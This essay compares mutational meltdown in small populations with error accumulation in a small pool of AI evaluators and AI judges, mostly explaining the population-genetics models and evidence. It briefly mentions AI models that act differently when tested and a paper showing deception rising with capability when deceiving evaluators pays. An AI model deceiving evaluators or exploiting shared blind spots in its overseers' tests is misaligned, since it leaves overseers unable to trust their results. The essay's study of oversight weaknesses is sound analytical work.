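# Mutational meltdown as an analogy for errors in a small pool of AI evaluators

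## What a mutational meltdown is, and what is claimed about evaluators

A mutational meltdown is a loop in which harmful mutations shrink a population, and the smaller population then collects harmful mutations faster, until it dies out. The biologists Michael Lynch and Wilfried Gabriel described the process in 1990 for organisms that reproduce asexually, and conservation biologists have since applied it to rare animals and plants. Something similar might happen among the people, organisations and AI models that test AI systems. If that group is small and its members think alike, mistakes could become established without any member noticing, and those mistakes could weaken the group and make it more prone to further mistakes. Whether the comparison is a good one depends on details of the biology that the word "meltdown" tends to obscure.

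### Chance and selection

Organisms copy their genes imperfectly when they reproduce, and each copying error is a mutation. Almost all mutations that affect an organism harm it, though usually only a little. Whitlock and Bürger (2004), in *Fixation of New Mutations in Small Populations*, put the average reduction in fitness (success at surviving and reproducing) from a new mutation at perhaps 2 to 15 percent for an animal that inherits it from both parents. Carriers of a harmful mutation leave fewer offspring, so the mutation becomes rarer over the generations, a process called selection. The selection coefficient, *s*, is the fraction by which a mutation lowers its carrier's survival or reproduction.

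Luck also affects how many offspring an animal leaves. A flood may drown one litter and spare another, regardless of their genes. When luck of this kind makes a gene variant more or less common, the change is called genetic drift. Drift can spread even a harmful variant until every member of the population has it, which geneticists call fixation. Selection then cannot remove the variant, because the population no longer contains a better version of the gene. The population can regain a better version only through a new mutation or from an outsider that still carries the old one.

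Suppose that a harmful gene variant lowers its carrier's fitness by 1 percent per copy (animals have two copies of most genes), and that half the copies of that gene in a herd are the harmful variant. Selection then lowers the harmful share by about a quarter of a percentage point per generation, whether the herd has 10 animals or 10,000. Chance also moves the share up or down each generation, typically by about 11 percentage points in the herd of 10 but only about a third of a point in the herd of 10,000. These random changes partly cancel over time, while selection always pushes in the same direction. Over a hundred generations in the large herd, selection therefore moves the share by more than 20 points and chance by three or four. In the small herd, selection's quarter-point push is too small to notice among the much larger random changes.

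A real mutation starts as a single copy in one animal. The standard formula, which Whitlock and Bürger set out, gives a new variant that reduces fitness by the same 1 percent about a 4.1 percent chance of eventually reaching fixation in the herd of 10. A variant with no effect would have a 5 percent chance, so the harm lowers the chance by less than a fifth. In the herd of 10,000, the chance is practically zero, even after allowing for the thousand times as many mutations that arise there each generation.

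A head count of ten thousand animals is usually too high a number to use in this calculation, however, because a few males may father most of the young, or numbers may crash in a bad year. Geneticists therefore use the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. Bad years lower it sharply. A population that numbers 1,000, then 1,000, then 10 in three successive generations drifts about as much as a steady population of 29. Whitlock and Bürger cite a review in which the effective size was often a tenth of the head count or less.

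### The loop

Small populations collect mildly harmful variants. That alone is not a meltdown, because most species produce far more young than they need. If each adult produces ten offspring, the next generation is smaller than the last only when, on average, fewer than one in ten survive. *The Mutational Meltdown in Asexual Populations* (Lynch, Burger and colleagues, 1993) models this process. Mutations build up for a long time while the population stays the same size and only the surplus of offspring shrinks. Then the average adult begins to leave fewer than one surviving offspring. The population shrinks, which strengthens drift, so selection removes fewer of the next mutations and the population shrinks further. This last phase is short compared with the first, so population counts would show no problem for most of the population's history.

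The danger of meltdown is greatest in asexual populations, because a parent passes on all its mutations and its offspring add new ones. If the least mutated individuals happen to leave no offspring, only a rare lucky mutation can restore a class with so few mutations. Geneticists call this loss Muller's ratchet, after Hermann Muller. Sexual reproduction can combine two damaged sets of genes into one with fewer mutations, which is why Lynch and colleagues thought meltdowns unlikely to matter much in sexual species with an effective population of more than a few hundred.

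A mutational meltdown can also begin with a high mutation rate rather than a small population. Lansch-Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022), in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, study drugs that raise a virus's mutation rate until it dies out.

Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026), in *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*, call the role of genetics in extinction an open question. They also find that small populations suffer from "mutational drought", a shortage of helpful mutations that occurs because there are fewer individuals to produce them. In their models, drought matters nearly as much as meltdown when the environment is stable, and usually more when it changes.

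### The claim about evaluators

An AI evaluator tests what an AI system can do and how it behaves, such as whether it will help a user break into a computer network or whether it acts differently when it detects a test. An auditor checks more broadly whether a developer's safety claims and procedures hold up. Some evaluators and auditors work for developers, others for governments or independent organisations. Many tests now also rely on an AI judge, an AI model that grades the output of another. Together, these people and AI judges make up the evaluator pool, and developers act on its findings. According to *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026), scores on standard tests dominate decisions about which models to release.

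In the analogy, an unnoticed error stands for a harmful mutation, detection and correction for selection, the evaluator pool for the population, and the loss of working oversight for extinction. A pool could be extinct in this sense and still publish reports, but its verdicts would no longer distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones.

A scoring script might count every answer that begins with an apology as a refusal. Some models apologise and then help anyway, so the script would make them look safer than they are. If another team copies the script to save time, and a third trains an AI judge on its scores, the error is passed on, somewhat as a mutation is passed to offspring. If every evaluator in the pool derives from that script, the error has reached something like fixation, the point at which every member of a population carries a mutation, and comparing the evaluators would not reveal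 it.

The analogy amounts to a testable claim that when an evaluator pool shrinks, a larger share of errors escapes it, and the escaped errors then shrink the pool further. The claim fails if losing evaluators leaves the share of escaped errors unchanged. It also fails if a run of embarrassing errors tends to bring in money and new evaluators, which is at least as easy to imagine as errors driving them away. There is also a counterpart to drought, in which a small pool might suffer less from old mistakes than from having too few people to invent better tests. The remedy would then be different.

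### Six conditions

A process is a mutational meltdown only if it meets all of the following conditions. A process that meets only some of them may still do harm.

1. **Errors keep arriving.** This is the easiest condition to meet. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Errors Become Consensus* (2026), a guest post on a blog about academic publishing, describes suspect papers entering the scientific literature faster than editors and institutions can detect and retract them.

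2. **Errors are passed on.** A mistake confined to one report is like a mutation in an animal that has no young. Copied code, trained newcomers and AI judges fitted to old verdicts can all give a mistake descendants. The Scholarly Kitchen adds that language models repeat flawed claims, and that each repetition dilutes the original doubt and makes the claim look better corroborated.

3. **The pool removes errors less well when it is small.** In genetics this follows from the arithmetic of drift. Among evaluators it needs a reason of its own, and the likeliest is that different people catch different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study that had 45 scientists judge reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, found little overlap between independent human reviewers. A reviewer who leaves therefore takes away catches that nobody else would have made.

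4. **Accumulated errors shrink the pool.** Without this step errors pile up but no loop forms. It comes almost free in biology, where harmful mutations kill their carriers or leave them childless. A mistaken auditor suffers no such fate, and may even prosper if clients like clean reports. Biology has exceptions as well: *Contaminant driven genetic erosion and associated hypotheses on alleles loss* points out that most species produce more young than their habitat can support, so that others take the places of those that fail. A profession with a queue of recruits would have the same cushion.

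5. **Nothing from outside corrects the errors.** Conservationists sometimes save a small population by bringing in outsiders to breed, which they call genetic rescue. It can misfire, as Mawass and colleagues note, because migrants from a large population may carry hidden harmful variants of their own. For evaluators, rescue could come from an accident that exposes a faulty test, or from a specialist in another field who tries the test and finds the fault.

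6. **Each error is mild enough to survive.** A mutation that kills its carrier at once cannot turn Muller's ratchet, as Lynch and colleagues observe. Inbreeding can even help to clear out strongly harmful mutations by exposing their effects, a process known as purging. The worst damage comes from mutations that are mild enough to spread and costly enough to matter. A test that crashes gets its repair the same afternoon, whereas one that flatters every model by two points may last for years.

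The weakest part of the analogy seems to be the requirement that errors shrink the pool. Harmful mutations naturally reduce a population's size, but someone has to identify a mechanism by which evaluators' errors would reduce their number.

### The nearest published arguments

Nobody appears to have published this analogy for AI evaluators. It is a hypothesis assembled from separate literatures, and the closest arguments each lack part of it.

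Bergstrom and Gross (2026) describe a "peer-review meltdown" in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*. It starts when scientists submit more papers to journals. Editors must then overwork their best reviewers or turn to worse ones, and verdicts become less accurate. Inaccurate verdicts give a weak paper a better chance at a prestigious journal, so more authors submit there and the load rises again. This is a feedback loop in a pool of evaluators, but overload drives it, and no reviewer in the model inherits an earlier reviewer's mistake.

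In the model, the feedback loop magnifies and prolongs a disturbance, but the system settles afterwards. Bergstrom and Gross told the University of Washington in an interview that peer review "isn't going to suddenly collapse". *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) summarises work by Liu and Tan, who analysed much the same cycle under the name "review death spiral" and found that it pushes the system towards a sharp collapse. Feedback between load and accuracy can evidently lead to a new balance or to collapse, depending on the model, so finding a loop among AI evaluators would not be enough to establish a meltdown.

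Researchers have already applied population genetics to AI testing, but with the AI models as the evolving population rather than the evaluators. In Eicher's simulations, the models' "beliefs" spread or vanish according to test scores, and the evaluator is part of the environment. Eicher sets the evaluator's skill to stay constant in most runs and improve in some, but it never declines, which a meltdown of evaluators would require. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also treats AI programs as the evolving population, and shows that deception rises alongside capability when deceiving the evaluator adds to a program's success.

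*Our Big Oops*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, applies the ideas of drift and weak selection to whole civilisations. Hanson argues that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into nearly a single world culture and that cultures now rarely die, so harmful norms can drift in with little to remove them. His argument depends much more on how similar cultures have become than on how many there are.

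### Small, homogeneous and shrinking pools

Sameness, small numbers and falling numbers are easy to run together, and they do their damage in different ways.

In a small population of steady size, drift fixes harmful variants at a roughly constant rate, and the population can last a long time if it produces enough surplus offspring.

Selection acts on differences between members, so it is weak in a homogeneous pool, however large. Lynch and colleagues describe a new asexual population descended from a single founder. It grows quickly to full size, but selection is weak at first because all its members carry nearly the same mutations. AI reviewers may form such a pool. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared AI and human reviews, including real ones from the 2026 round of the machine-learning conference ICLR. AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another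 about 9 to 10 percent more than human reviews did, and AI reviews of different papers between 4 and 40 percent more. Agreement doesn't prove error, since two good reviewers will agree on an obvious flaw. But copies of one AI judge can share a blind spot, a kind of error that none of them can detect, and adding more copies would not help them detect it.

The useful count for evaluators is therefore the effective number of evaluators, meaning the number of fully independent evaluators whose combined judgment would be as reliable as that of the real, partly correlated group. This differs from effective population size, which measures how strongly luck affects reproduction rather than how independent judgments are. Both numbers are usually smaller than the head count.

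Selection is weaker in a shrinking population than in a stable one of the same current size. Whitlock and Bürger give an approximation for steadily declining populations, under which a population of 1,000 that shrinks by half a percent each generation is as likely to fix a variant that reduces fitness by 1 percent as if its effective size were only 500.

A pool of evaluators can shrink for many reasons, such as a funder losing interest or a developer hiring the staff away. These losses may make errors harder to catch, but they are part of a meltdown only if earlier errors caused them.

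## The mathematical model of a meltdown

### Muller's ratchet

Hermann Muller described the ratchet in 1964, and Joseph Felsenstein named it in 1974 after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. Once every individual in an asexual population carries at least one harmful mutation, those with exactly one become the least mutated class. Chance can eliminate them too, and later those with two.

The ratchet turns more often when fewer individuals are in the least mutated class. In 1978, John Haigh calculated the size of this class for a very large population in which mutation and selection have reached a balance. If each newborn acquires on average μ new harmful mutations, each with selection coefficient *s*, then a share e^(−μ/*s*) of the population carries none. With μ = 0.1 and *s* = 0.02, the share is about 0.7 percent. A population of 10,000 then has about 67 mutation-free members and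 is very unlikely to lose them all in any one generation. A population of 1,000 has about seven. A population of 100 has on average less than one, so it loses the class almost at once.

Higher mutation rates expose even huge populations to the ratchet. Lynch and colleagues mostly assume one new mutation per birth and *s* = 0.025. At those values, only about 4 in a billion billion individuals would be free of mutations, so no real population would contain one. Among evaluators, the least mutated class might be the few people who still know what a test was first meant to measure, and the ratchet would turn when the last of them left.

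### Letting the population shrink

Like most researchers who worked on the ratchet, Haigh assumed that the population stayed the same size however many mutations it accumulated. Gabriel, Lynch and Bürger (1993), in *Muller's Ratchet and Mutational Meltdowns*, remark that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that the mutations are harmful. Lynch and Gabriel had dropped the assumption in 1990, and the model they later developed with Reinhard Bürger repeats four steps each generation.

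1. Each adult produces *R* offspring.
2. Each newborn inherits all of its parent's mutations and acquires some new ones. The number of new ones follows the Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare and independent events, with an average of μ. If μ is 0.5, about 61 percent of newborns acquire none, 30 percent acquire one and 9 percent acquire more.
3. A newborn with *n* mutations survives to adulthood with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*. At *s* = 0.01, ten mutations leave it a 90 percent chance and a hundred leave it 37 percent.
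4. If more than *K* newborns survive, random deaths bring the number down to *K*, the carrying capacity, which is the largest population that the habitat can support.

The model leaves out disease, bad weather and every other cause of death, so its populations last longer than real ones would.

The surplus of young runs out when average survival falls to 1/*R*. With *R* = 10 and *s* = 0.01, that takes about 229 mutations per individual. With *R* = 100, it takes about 458, so having ten times as many offspring only doubles the number of mutations each individual can carry. Lynch and colleagues accordingly find that extinction time grows with the logarithm of *R*.

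The population passes through three phases before going extinct. In the first, its members are too alike for selection to remove many mutations, so mutations build up almost as fast as they arise. In the second, the members differ enough for selection to remove a steady share of new mutations. At μ = 1 and *s* = 0.025, that share is about 42 percent when *K* is 100 and 67 percent when *K* is 10,000. In the third, the population declines, its members become more alike again, and the share falls towards zero.

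Lansch-Justen and colleagues derive a formula for this last phase by assuming that selection has stopped. For a population of 1,000 with μ = 1 and *s* = 0.005, the formula gives about 800 members 10 generations after the decline begins, 220 after 25, 20 after 40 and one after 53. An evaluator pool with plenty of spare staff could similarly absorb errors for years before its numbers fell.

### The chance that a harmful mutation takes over

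The loop depends on selection working less well in a smaller population. When mutations arise one at a time, a formula that Gabriel and colleagues adapt from the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives the chance *u* that a single new harmful mutation spreads to every member of an asexual population of size *N*:

*u* = (e^(2*s*) − 1) / (e^(2*Ns*) − 1)

It applies to organisms with one copy of each gene, which is why the results differ a little from those for the herds in the previous section. A mutation with no effect has a chance of 1/*N*, since each member of the population is equally likely to become the ancestor of all later ones. For a mutation that lowers survival by 1 percent, the formula gives:

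| Population size | Chance of fixation, *s* = 0.01 | Chance for a harmless mutation | Harmful as a share of harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 10% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.32% | 1% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 4 in 100 billion | 0.1% | 0.000004% |

The most important column is the last, which compares how fast each population fixes harmful mutations with how fast it would fix them if selection did nothing. The rate without selection is the same for every population size, because a population ten times larger produces ten times as many mutations but each is a tenth as likely to become fixed (1/100 instead of 1/10, for example). Selection blocks 9 percent of the fixations in the population of 10, 68 percent in the population of 100 and practically all of them in the population of 1,000. For evaluators, the equivalent would be a curve showing how many planted errors pools of different sizes miss.

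The formula becomes inaccurate when mutations arrive quickly. It implies that an asexual population of 512 with μ = 0.5 and *s* = 0.01 would fix one mutation about every 5,400 generations. In Gabriel and colleagues' simulations, such populations were extinct after about 1,300 generations. The formula treats each mutation as if it were the only one present. In an asexual population with a high mutation rate, individuals that lack one harmful mutation usually carry others, so selection is less effective at favoring good lineages over bad ones.

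Lynch and colleagues show that at high mutation rates, the best class can also disappear without any bad luck in reproduction. Suppose it has five members. The chance that they leave no descendants is about 0.7 percent. If they leave five and μ is 1, there is a 10 percent chance that each of the five has a new mutation. At μ = 0.1, that chance is below one in 100,000, and bad luck in reproduction is the main danger. Similarly, if new errors arise fast enough, they might ruin a large evaluator pool as well as a small one.

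### How long populations last

Gabriel and colleagues simulated 1,024 populations for each combination of carrying capacity and harm per mutation. In the version below, the survivors always fill the habitat with *K* newborns, and the population dies out when none of those newborns survives. The figures are mean extinction times in generations, with one new mutation for every two births (μ = 0.5).

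| Carrying capacity *K* | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.01 | *s* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38 | 197 | 1,342 |
| 32 | 96 | 472 | 3,578 |
| 128 | 206 | 846 | 6,409 |
| 512 | 428 | 1,308 | 9,529 |

At *s* = 0.01, a population 64 times larger lasts less than seven times as long. Slow breeding has a much larger effect. When the average adult can produce at most about 1.6 offspring, the populations with a capacity of 512 last 175 generations instead of 1,308.

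Population size affects extinction time far more when mutations are rare. With one mutation per hundred births and *s* = 0.1, increasing the capacity from 8 to 32 raises the mean extinction time from 1,295 to 16,917 generations, a factor of thirteen. At the higher mutation rate in the table, the same increase in capacity multiplies the time by only two and a half. Adding evaluators might therefore help most in fields where new errors are rare.

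A small population would collect mutations even without the loop, so these extinction times don't show how much the loop contributes. In *Quantifying the Mutational Meltdown in Diploid Populations* (2013), Coron, Méléard and colleagues isolate its effect in a model of a sexual population whose size fluctuates at random. Each fixed mutation raises the death rate, which lowers the average population size and makes the next fixation come sooner. They compare this with a null model in which fixations keep coming at the original pace. The population shrinks faster with the loop, but the acceleration is milder than earlier theory predicted. Anyone who suspected a similar loop among evaluators would have to compare the pool's errors with an estimate of how many it would have collected if its size had stayed the same.

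Coron and colleagues also warn against judging the risk of extinction by average population size alone. A population may be small because few individuals are born or because many die, and the risk can differ between the two cases.

### Mild errors and partial repair

Moderately harmful mutations were the most dangerous in the simulations too. With a capacity of 8 and one mutation per hundred births, populations lasted 20,804 generations when each mutation lowered survival by 46 percent. They lasted 2,598 generations at 28 percent, 1,295 at 10 percent and 5,609 at 1 percent.

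According to the fixation formula, a mutation with *s* = 0.10 is about half as likely to fix in a population of eight as one with *s* = 0.01, but it does ten times the harm. A mutation with *s* = 0.46 does even more harm, but selection removes nearly all such mutations before they fix.

Selection is more effective in larger populations, so the mutations that do the most damage there are milder. Gabriel and colleagues put the most dangerous mutational effect at around 0.1 or less for asexual populations of more than a few hundred, if μ is at most 1. For sexual populations, Whitlock and Bürger put it near 0.4 divided by the effective population size. At an effective size of 100, such a mutation reduces fitness by 0.4 percent per copy. If pools of evaluators resemble populations in this respect, the errors that threaten a large pool are smaller than those that threaten a small one.

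Surprisingly, repair can shorten a lineage's life. A break through both strands of a DNA molecule usually kills the cell unless the cell repairs it, and an imperfect repair leaves a smaller mutation. The cell survives, but its descendants inherit the mutation. In the populations of eight, if repair made each mutation lower survival by 10 percent instead of 46, a newborn with one mutation would have a 90 percent chance of surviving instead of 54 percent. But the population's expected life would fall from 20,804 generations to 1,295. Even if each mutation lowered survival by only 1 percent, the population would be worse off than with no repair. For evaluators, the equivalent would be a hasty patch that stops a grading script from crashing but leaves its scores slightly wrong.

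Gabriel and colleagues wondered whether evolution might therefore favour poor repair in asexual organisms. They simulated two neighbouring populations that exchanged migrants. Every mutation was lethal in one lineage and less harmful in the other, and when one population died out, offspring from its neighbour took over the empty habitat. The lineage with lethal mutations was more likely to win unless the other lineage's mutations were mild enough, and in larger populations they had to be milder still. The simulation shows only that such evolution is possible, which is all the biologists claim. They also mention that mitochondria have lost all their own DNA repair genes, which would fit the idea.

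### Mutations that spare their carriers

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry a small set of their own genes. Animals usually inherit them from only one parent, without recombination (the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction). The effective number passed from one generation to the next is usually below a few hundred and sometimes only three or four. Each line of mitochondria is therefore a tiny asexual population living inside a host.

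Some mutations slow a mitochondrion's own copying, so healthier mitochondria in the same cell outbreed it. Gabriel and colleagues calculate that a line subject only to such mutations would last for thousands to millions of host-cell generations. But most mitochondrial genes serve the host's metabolism. A mutation in one of those genes can weaken the host without slowing the mitochondrion's copying, so selection within the cell does not act against it.

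A line of *K* mitochondria produces *K*μ such mutations per generation, and each has a 1/*K* chance of taking over, so the line fixes mutations at the rate μ regardless of *K*. With μ between 0.001 and 0.01, Gabriel and colleagues expect a line to die out within a few hundred to several thousand host-cell generations, and they doubt that any line could avoid extinction. Mutations with a higher *s* bring extinction sooner, whereas in other asexual populations a high enough *s* protects against meltdown.

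Only competition between hosts can protect mitochondria from meltdown, as hosts with damaged mitochondria die and others take their place. Lynch and colleagues point out that mitochondria have existed for about a billion years, so this competition must be effective. It sometimes has to work against selection inside the cell, because certain mitochondria that have lost large pieces of DNA copy themselves faster than healthy ones and can kill the host. Evaluators whose mistakes hurt the public but not their own business would be in the same position as mitochondria, and adding more of them would not protect against meltdown.

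### Why sex protects larger populations

Suppose two parents each carry 20 harmful mutations, all in different genes and each in a single copy. Each mutation has an even chance of reaching a given child. The child inherits 20 on average, but commonly anywhere from 14 to 26. Some children therefore carry fewer mutations than either parent, which is impossible without sex, so a lost class can reappear. Recombination also separates good genes from bad ones, so selection can remove a harmful mutation without discarding the rest of the genome.

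A formula in Whitlock and Bürger shows how much difference this makes. It gives the approximate time before a sexual population's surplus of young runs out. For one new harmful mutation per individual per generation, a cost of 1 percent per copy and an initial tenfold surplus, the results are as follows:

| Effective population size | Generations until decline |
|---|---|
| 50 | 740 |
| 100 | 3,100 |
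| 200 | 86,000 |
| 300 | 3.1 million |

Here, a population with six times the effective size survives more than four thousand times as long, whereas in the asexual simulations a population 64 times as large lasted less than seven times as long. The rule of thumb about a few hundred individuals comes from this steep increase in survival time with effective size.

But that rule depends on all mutations being equally harmful. If their effects vary, the mildest ones still become fixed in populations large enough to stop the rest. In Whitlock and Bürger's approximation for one such mixture, the rate of decline is inversely proportional to the square of the effective population size, so doubling that size cuts the rate to a quarter. A larger population therefore still helps, but much less than the table suggests.

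Mawass and colleagues include helpful mutations in their model and calculate the population size at which these just offset the harmful ones. In their main example, with two new harmful mutations per individual and an unchanging environment, the critical effective size is about 3,700. Because selection on one gene interferes with selection on others, even distant ones, the actual number of individuals has to be about 4,600. A sexual population of a thousand could therefore be safe from extinction for a very long time and still be losing fitness.

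Very small sexual populations also risk having only one sex left. Gabriel, Bürger and Lynch modelled such populations in a chapter of Seitz and Loeschcke's *Species Conservation* (1991). They found that mildly harmful mutations cut the expected survival of populations of up to about 30 by several orders of magnitude, except in the very smallest. The mutations mostly act indirectly, by causing temporary dips in numbers during which one sex may be missing. All the members of a group of ten will be the same sex about once in 512 generations, compared with once in eight for a group of four.

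Evaluators might gain a benefit like that of sexual reproduction by exchanging parts of their tests. For example, a team with good questions but a faulty grading script could replace the script with another team's.

### Error catastrophe

All of these models keep the mutation rate constant, however damaged the population becomes. In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel described a process in which errors raise the error rate itself. Cells make proteins by translation, using machinery that consists partly of proteins. Faulty machinery makes more faulty proteins, some of which become parts of new machinery. Orgel suggested that this cycle might explain ageing.

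Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*, restate his model in one line:

*e*(*t* + 1) = *E* + α*e*(*t*)

Here *e*(*t*) is the error rate at time *t*, *E* is the rate at which perfect machinery would make errors, and α is the number of new errors each existing error causes. The error rate levels off at twice *E* if α is 0.5 and at ten times *E* if α is 0.9, but it never levels off if α is 1 or more. With α = 1.5 and *E* = 0.1 percent, the error rate passes 6 percent at the eighth step.

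The equation doesn't include population size, so an error catastrophe could happen in a population of any size. If each new AI judge learned from the previous judge's verdicts, α would be the number of errors that each error in the old judge caused in the new one.

Orgel's theory predicts that old cells should make more translation errors than young ones. Most experiments that tested this found no increase. *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* (2017) describes several such experiments from the 1980s, on human cells after long periods in culture, liver enzymes from old rats and the protein-building machinery of ageing mice. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the methods may have been too coarse to detect a small increase. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* (2022) reports that some studies of mammalian cells in culture did find more errors with age, but it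 describes the theory as refuted, mainly on theoretical grounds and by work on single-celled organisms.

Later research has had more success linking accuracy to lifespan. Long-lived rodent species tend to translate more accurately than short-lived ones, though the species differ in many other ways. *Increased fidelity of protein synthesis extends lifespan* (2021) notes that yeast with error-prone translation machinery dies sooner, and reports the converse, that more accurate protein synthesis lengthens life.

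Zheng and colleagues looked for a link between translation accuracy and lifespan within a single species, using 235 strains of yeast bred from the same two parents. They found no significant correlation until they excluded the shorter-lived strains, which would normally be suspicious. They argue that many strains die of something else before translation errors can matter, and their simulations produce the same pattern. In a more direct test, they replaced one gene in one parent strain with the other parent's version, which lowered translation errors by about 8 percent and lengthened life by about 9 percent.

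None of this shows a catastrophe, because a cell with more errors may die sooner even if the errors never multiply. All of the lifespan results would be compatible with an α below 1. Confirming Orgel's idea would require showing that errors cause further errors fast enough to run away, and the experiments that came closest to testing this mostly found no increase in errors.

### The drift barrier

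Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis also links population size to errors. It is meant to explain why organisms have not evolved to copy their DNA more accurately. Most mutations that matter are harmful, so selection should favour anything that lowers the mutation rate. But each improvement helps less than the one before, and eventually the benefit is too small for selection to outweigh genetic drift.

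A gene variant might slightly impair DNA repair and cause one extra harmful mutation per hundred births, with each mutation reducing fitness by 1 percent. In a sexual species, recombination soon separates the variant from the mutations it caused. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* (2024) cites Lynch's estimate that selection against the variant therefore reflects only the damage from one generation, here a fitness loss of 0.01 × 0.01, or one part in ten thousand. Drift overwhelms selection when the fitness loss is below about 1 divided by twice the effective population size, so only species with an effective size above about 5,000 could reliably get rid of this variant.

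The pattern across species supports the hypothesis. Single-celled organisms with complex cells, such as yeasts, have very large effective populations, and *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (2026) reports that their mutation rates per generation are 100 to 1,000 times lower than those of vertebrates. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues measured mutations that add or remove pieces of DNA in 14 species of bacteria and more complex organisms in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (2016), and again found higher rates where effective populations were smaller.

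Within mammals, or even within vertebrates, the evidence is less clear, partly because their effective population sizes vary much less. The length of reproductive life may also matter, according to *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* (2024), which also notes that accurate copying takes energy. At least one species, humans, has the inherited variation that mutation rates need in order to evolve. People inherit differences in how many new mutations they pass on, and *Dynamics of mutators of arbitrary dominance in humans* (2026) starts from this fact.

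The drift barrier could make a meltdown worse, because a population that stayed small for long enough would eventually make more copying errors as well as remove fewer of them. But the mutation rate need not keep rising. Selection removes more damaging variants more easily, so the rate tends to settle at a level that depends on population size. The equivalent for evaluators would be a limit on how accurate their methods become, reached when the remaining flaws are too minor to affect who gets hired, funded or copied.

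Mutation rates can also change quickly, in either direction. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* (2022) followed populations of asexual microbes, some of which lacked one of the main systems for correcting copying errors. These populations could not regain the missing system, but some soon evolved lower mutation rates by other means. This is consistent with the idea that DNA copying has several overlapping checks, and that selection acts on the total number of errors that get past all of them. When one check improves, selection on the others relaxes and they may deteriorate, much as an evaluator might become careless after learning that someone else will check the work.

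## What happened to real small populations

A mutational meltdown is hard to observe in nature because it destroys the population biologists would need to study. *Mammalian transposable elements and their impacts on genome evolution*, a review of how mobile pieces of DNA shape genomes, notes that research on meltdowns therefore tends to rely on theory and laboratory populations.

### Yeast in the laboratory

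In the laboratory experiment that the review cites, Zeyl, Mizesko and de Visser (2001) kept 12 populations of an ordinary strain of baker's yeast and 12 of an otherwise identical strain with about a hundred times the mutation rate. Every day they moved a fixed fraction of each culture into fresh food, which kept the effective population size near 250. A population that grew slowly had fewer cells by the end of the day, so fewer reached the next flask. This ensured that harmful mutations would shrink the population. If they had transferred a fixed number of cells instead, mutations could have accumulated without any feedback loop between mutations and population size.

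After 175 transfers, or about 2,900 generations, two of the 24 populations had died out, both from the high-mutation strain. The count alone is weak evidence, because if two populations had died by luck, both would have come from the high-mutation group about one time in four. But one of the two had died immediately after a large drop in fitness, and the experimenters had frozen samples from before and after the drop. Populations restarted from the later sample consistently died out again, while those from the earlier sample survived, so the cause of death was something the cells had inherited.

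The experimenters took this as direct evidence of a meltdown. The frozen samples show that damage shrank the population, but not that the shrinking sped up the damage, which is the effect that Coron and colleagues measured in their model. The yeast had to double about 16.6 times a day to keep up with the dilution, so a strain that managed only 16 doublings would lose about a third of its cells every day, even if it never acquired another mutation.

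The ordinary yeast populations did not tend to shrink, and on average they became fitter. The simulated populations in the previous section often died out in fewer than 2,900 generations, but most of them acquired harmful mutations far faster than ordinary yeast does.

Other organisms have died out faster in similar experiments. *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena* reports 1.25 extinctions per transfer in a single-celled freshwater organism, compared with 0.01 in the yeast experiment and 0.06 in one on bacteria. These rates also depend on how many populations each laboratory kept. The researchers doubt that ordinary mutations explain the difference. When *Tetrahymena* divides, it distributes the chromosomes of its main nucleus unevenly, so its descendants can gain or lose whole chromosomes. An extinction that looks like a meltdown can apparently have a partly different cause.

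### The last mammoths

Rising seas cut off Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, about 10,000 years ago. Mammoths survived there until about 4,000 years ago, long after they had disappeared from the mainland. In *Excess of genomic defects in a woolly mammoth on Wrangel island*, Rogers and Slatkin (2017) compared the genome of an island mammoth from about 4,300 years ago with that of a mainland mammoth from 45,000 years ago. They also examined a living Indian elephant. The effective population size of the mammoths was about 300 on the island and 13,000 on the mainland.

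| Type of defect | Mainland mammoth | Wrangel mammoth | Indian elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing stretches of at least 1,000 DNA letters | 21,346 | 27,228 | 28,095 |
| Genes with a missing section | 1,115 | 1,628 | 3,427 |
| Mutations that end a protein too early | 503 | 819 | 450 |
| The same, without those that DNA decay could mimic | 377 | 645 | 401 |

The island mammoth had more defects of every kind than the mainland one. A different mutation had broken each of its two copies of the *FOXQ1* gene. Mice without this gene have a shiny, translucent coat, which might have kept a mammoth less warm. Rogers and Slatkin described the pattern as consistent with "genomic meltdown". They argued that a brief population crash when the island formed could not have caused it, because in their simulations harmful mutations took hundreds of generations to build up in a small population. The review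 of mobile DNA later called Wrangel Island the best example of a mutational meltdown in mammals.

One animal from each population is weak evidence for a trend. The elephant had more missing DNA than the island mammoth, though usually on only one of its two chromosome copies, and its species is still alive. Rogers and Slatkin's simulations also produced a much smaller effect than they found in the genomes. The ratio of variation that alters proteins to variation that doesn't was 0.314 in the mainland mammoth and 0.370 in the island one, but in the simulations it rose only from 0.229 to 0.233. A high count of mutations also doesn't show that the mutations reduced the number of mammoths.

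*Mitogenome evolution in the last surviving woolly mammoth population* mentions that early studies of short pieces of DNA had already suggested a different history, in which the mammoths lost diversity abruptly when the island formed and then kept what remained for about 6,000 years.

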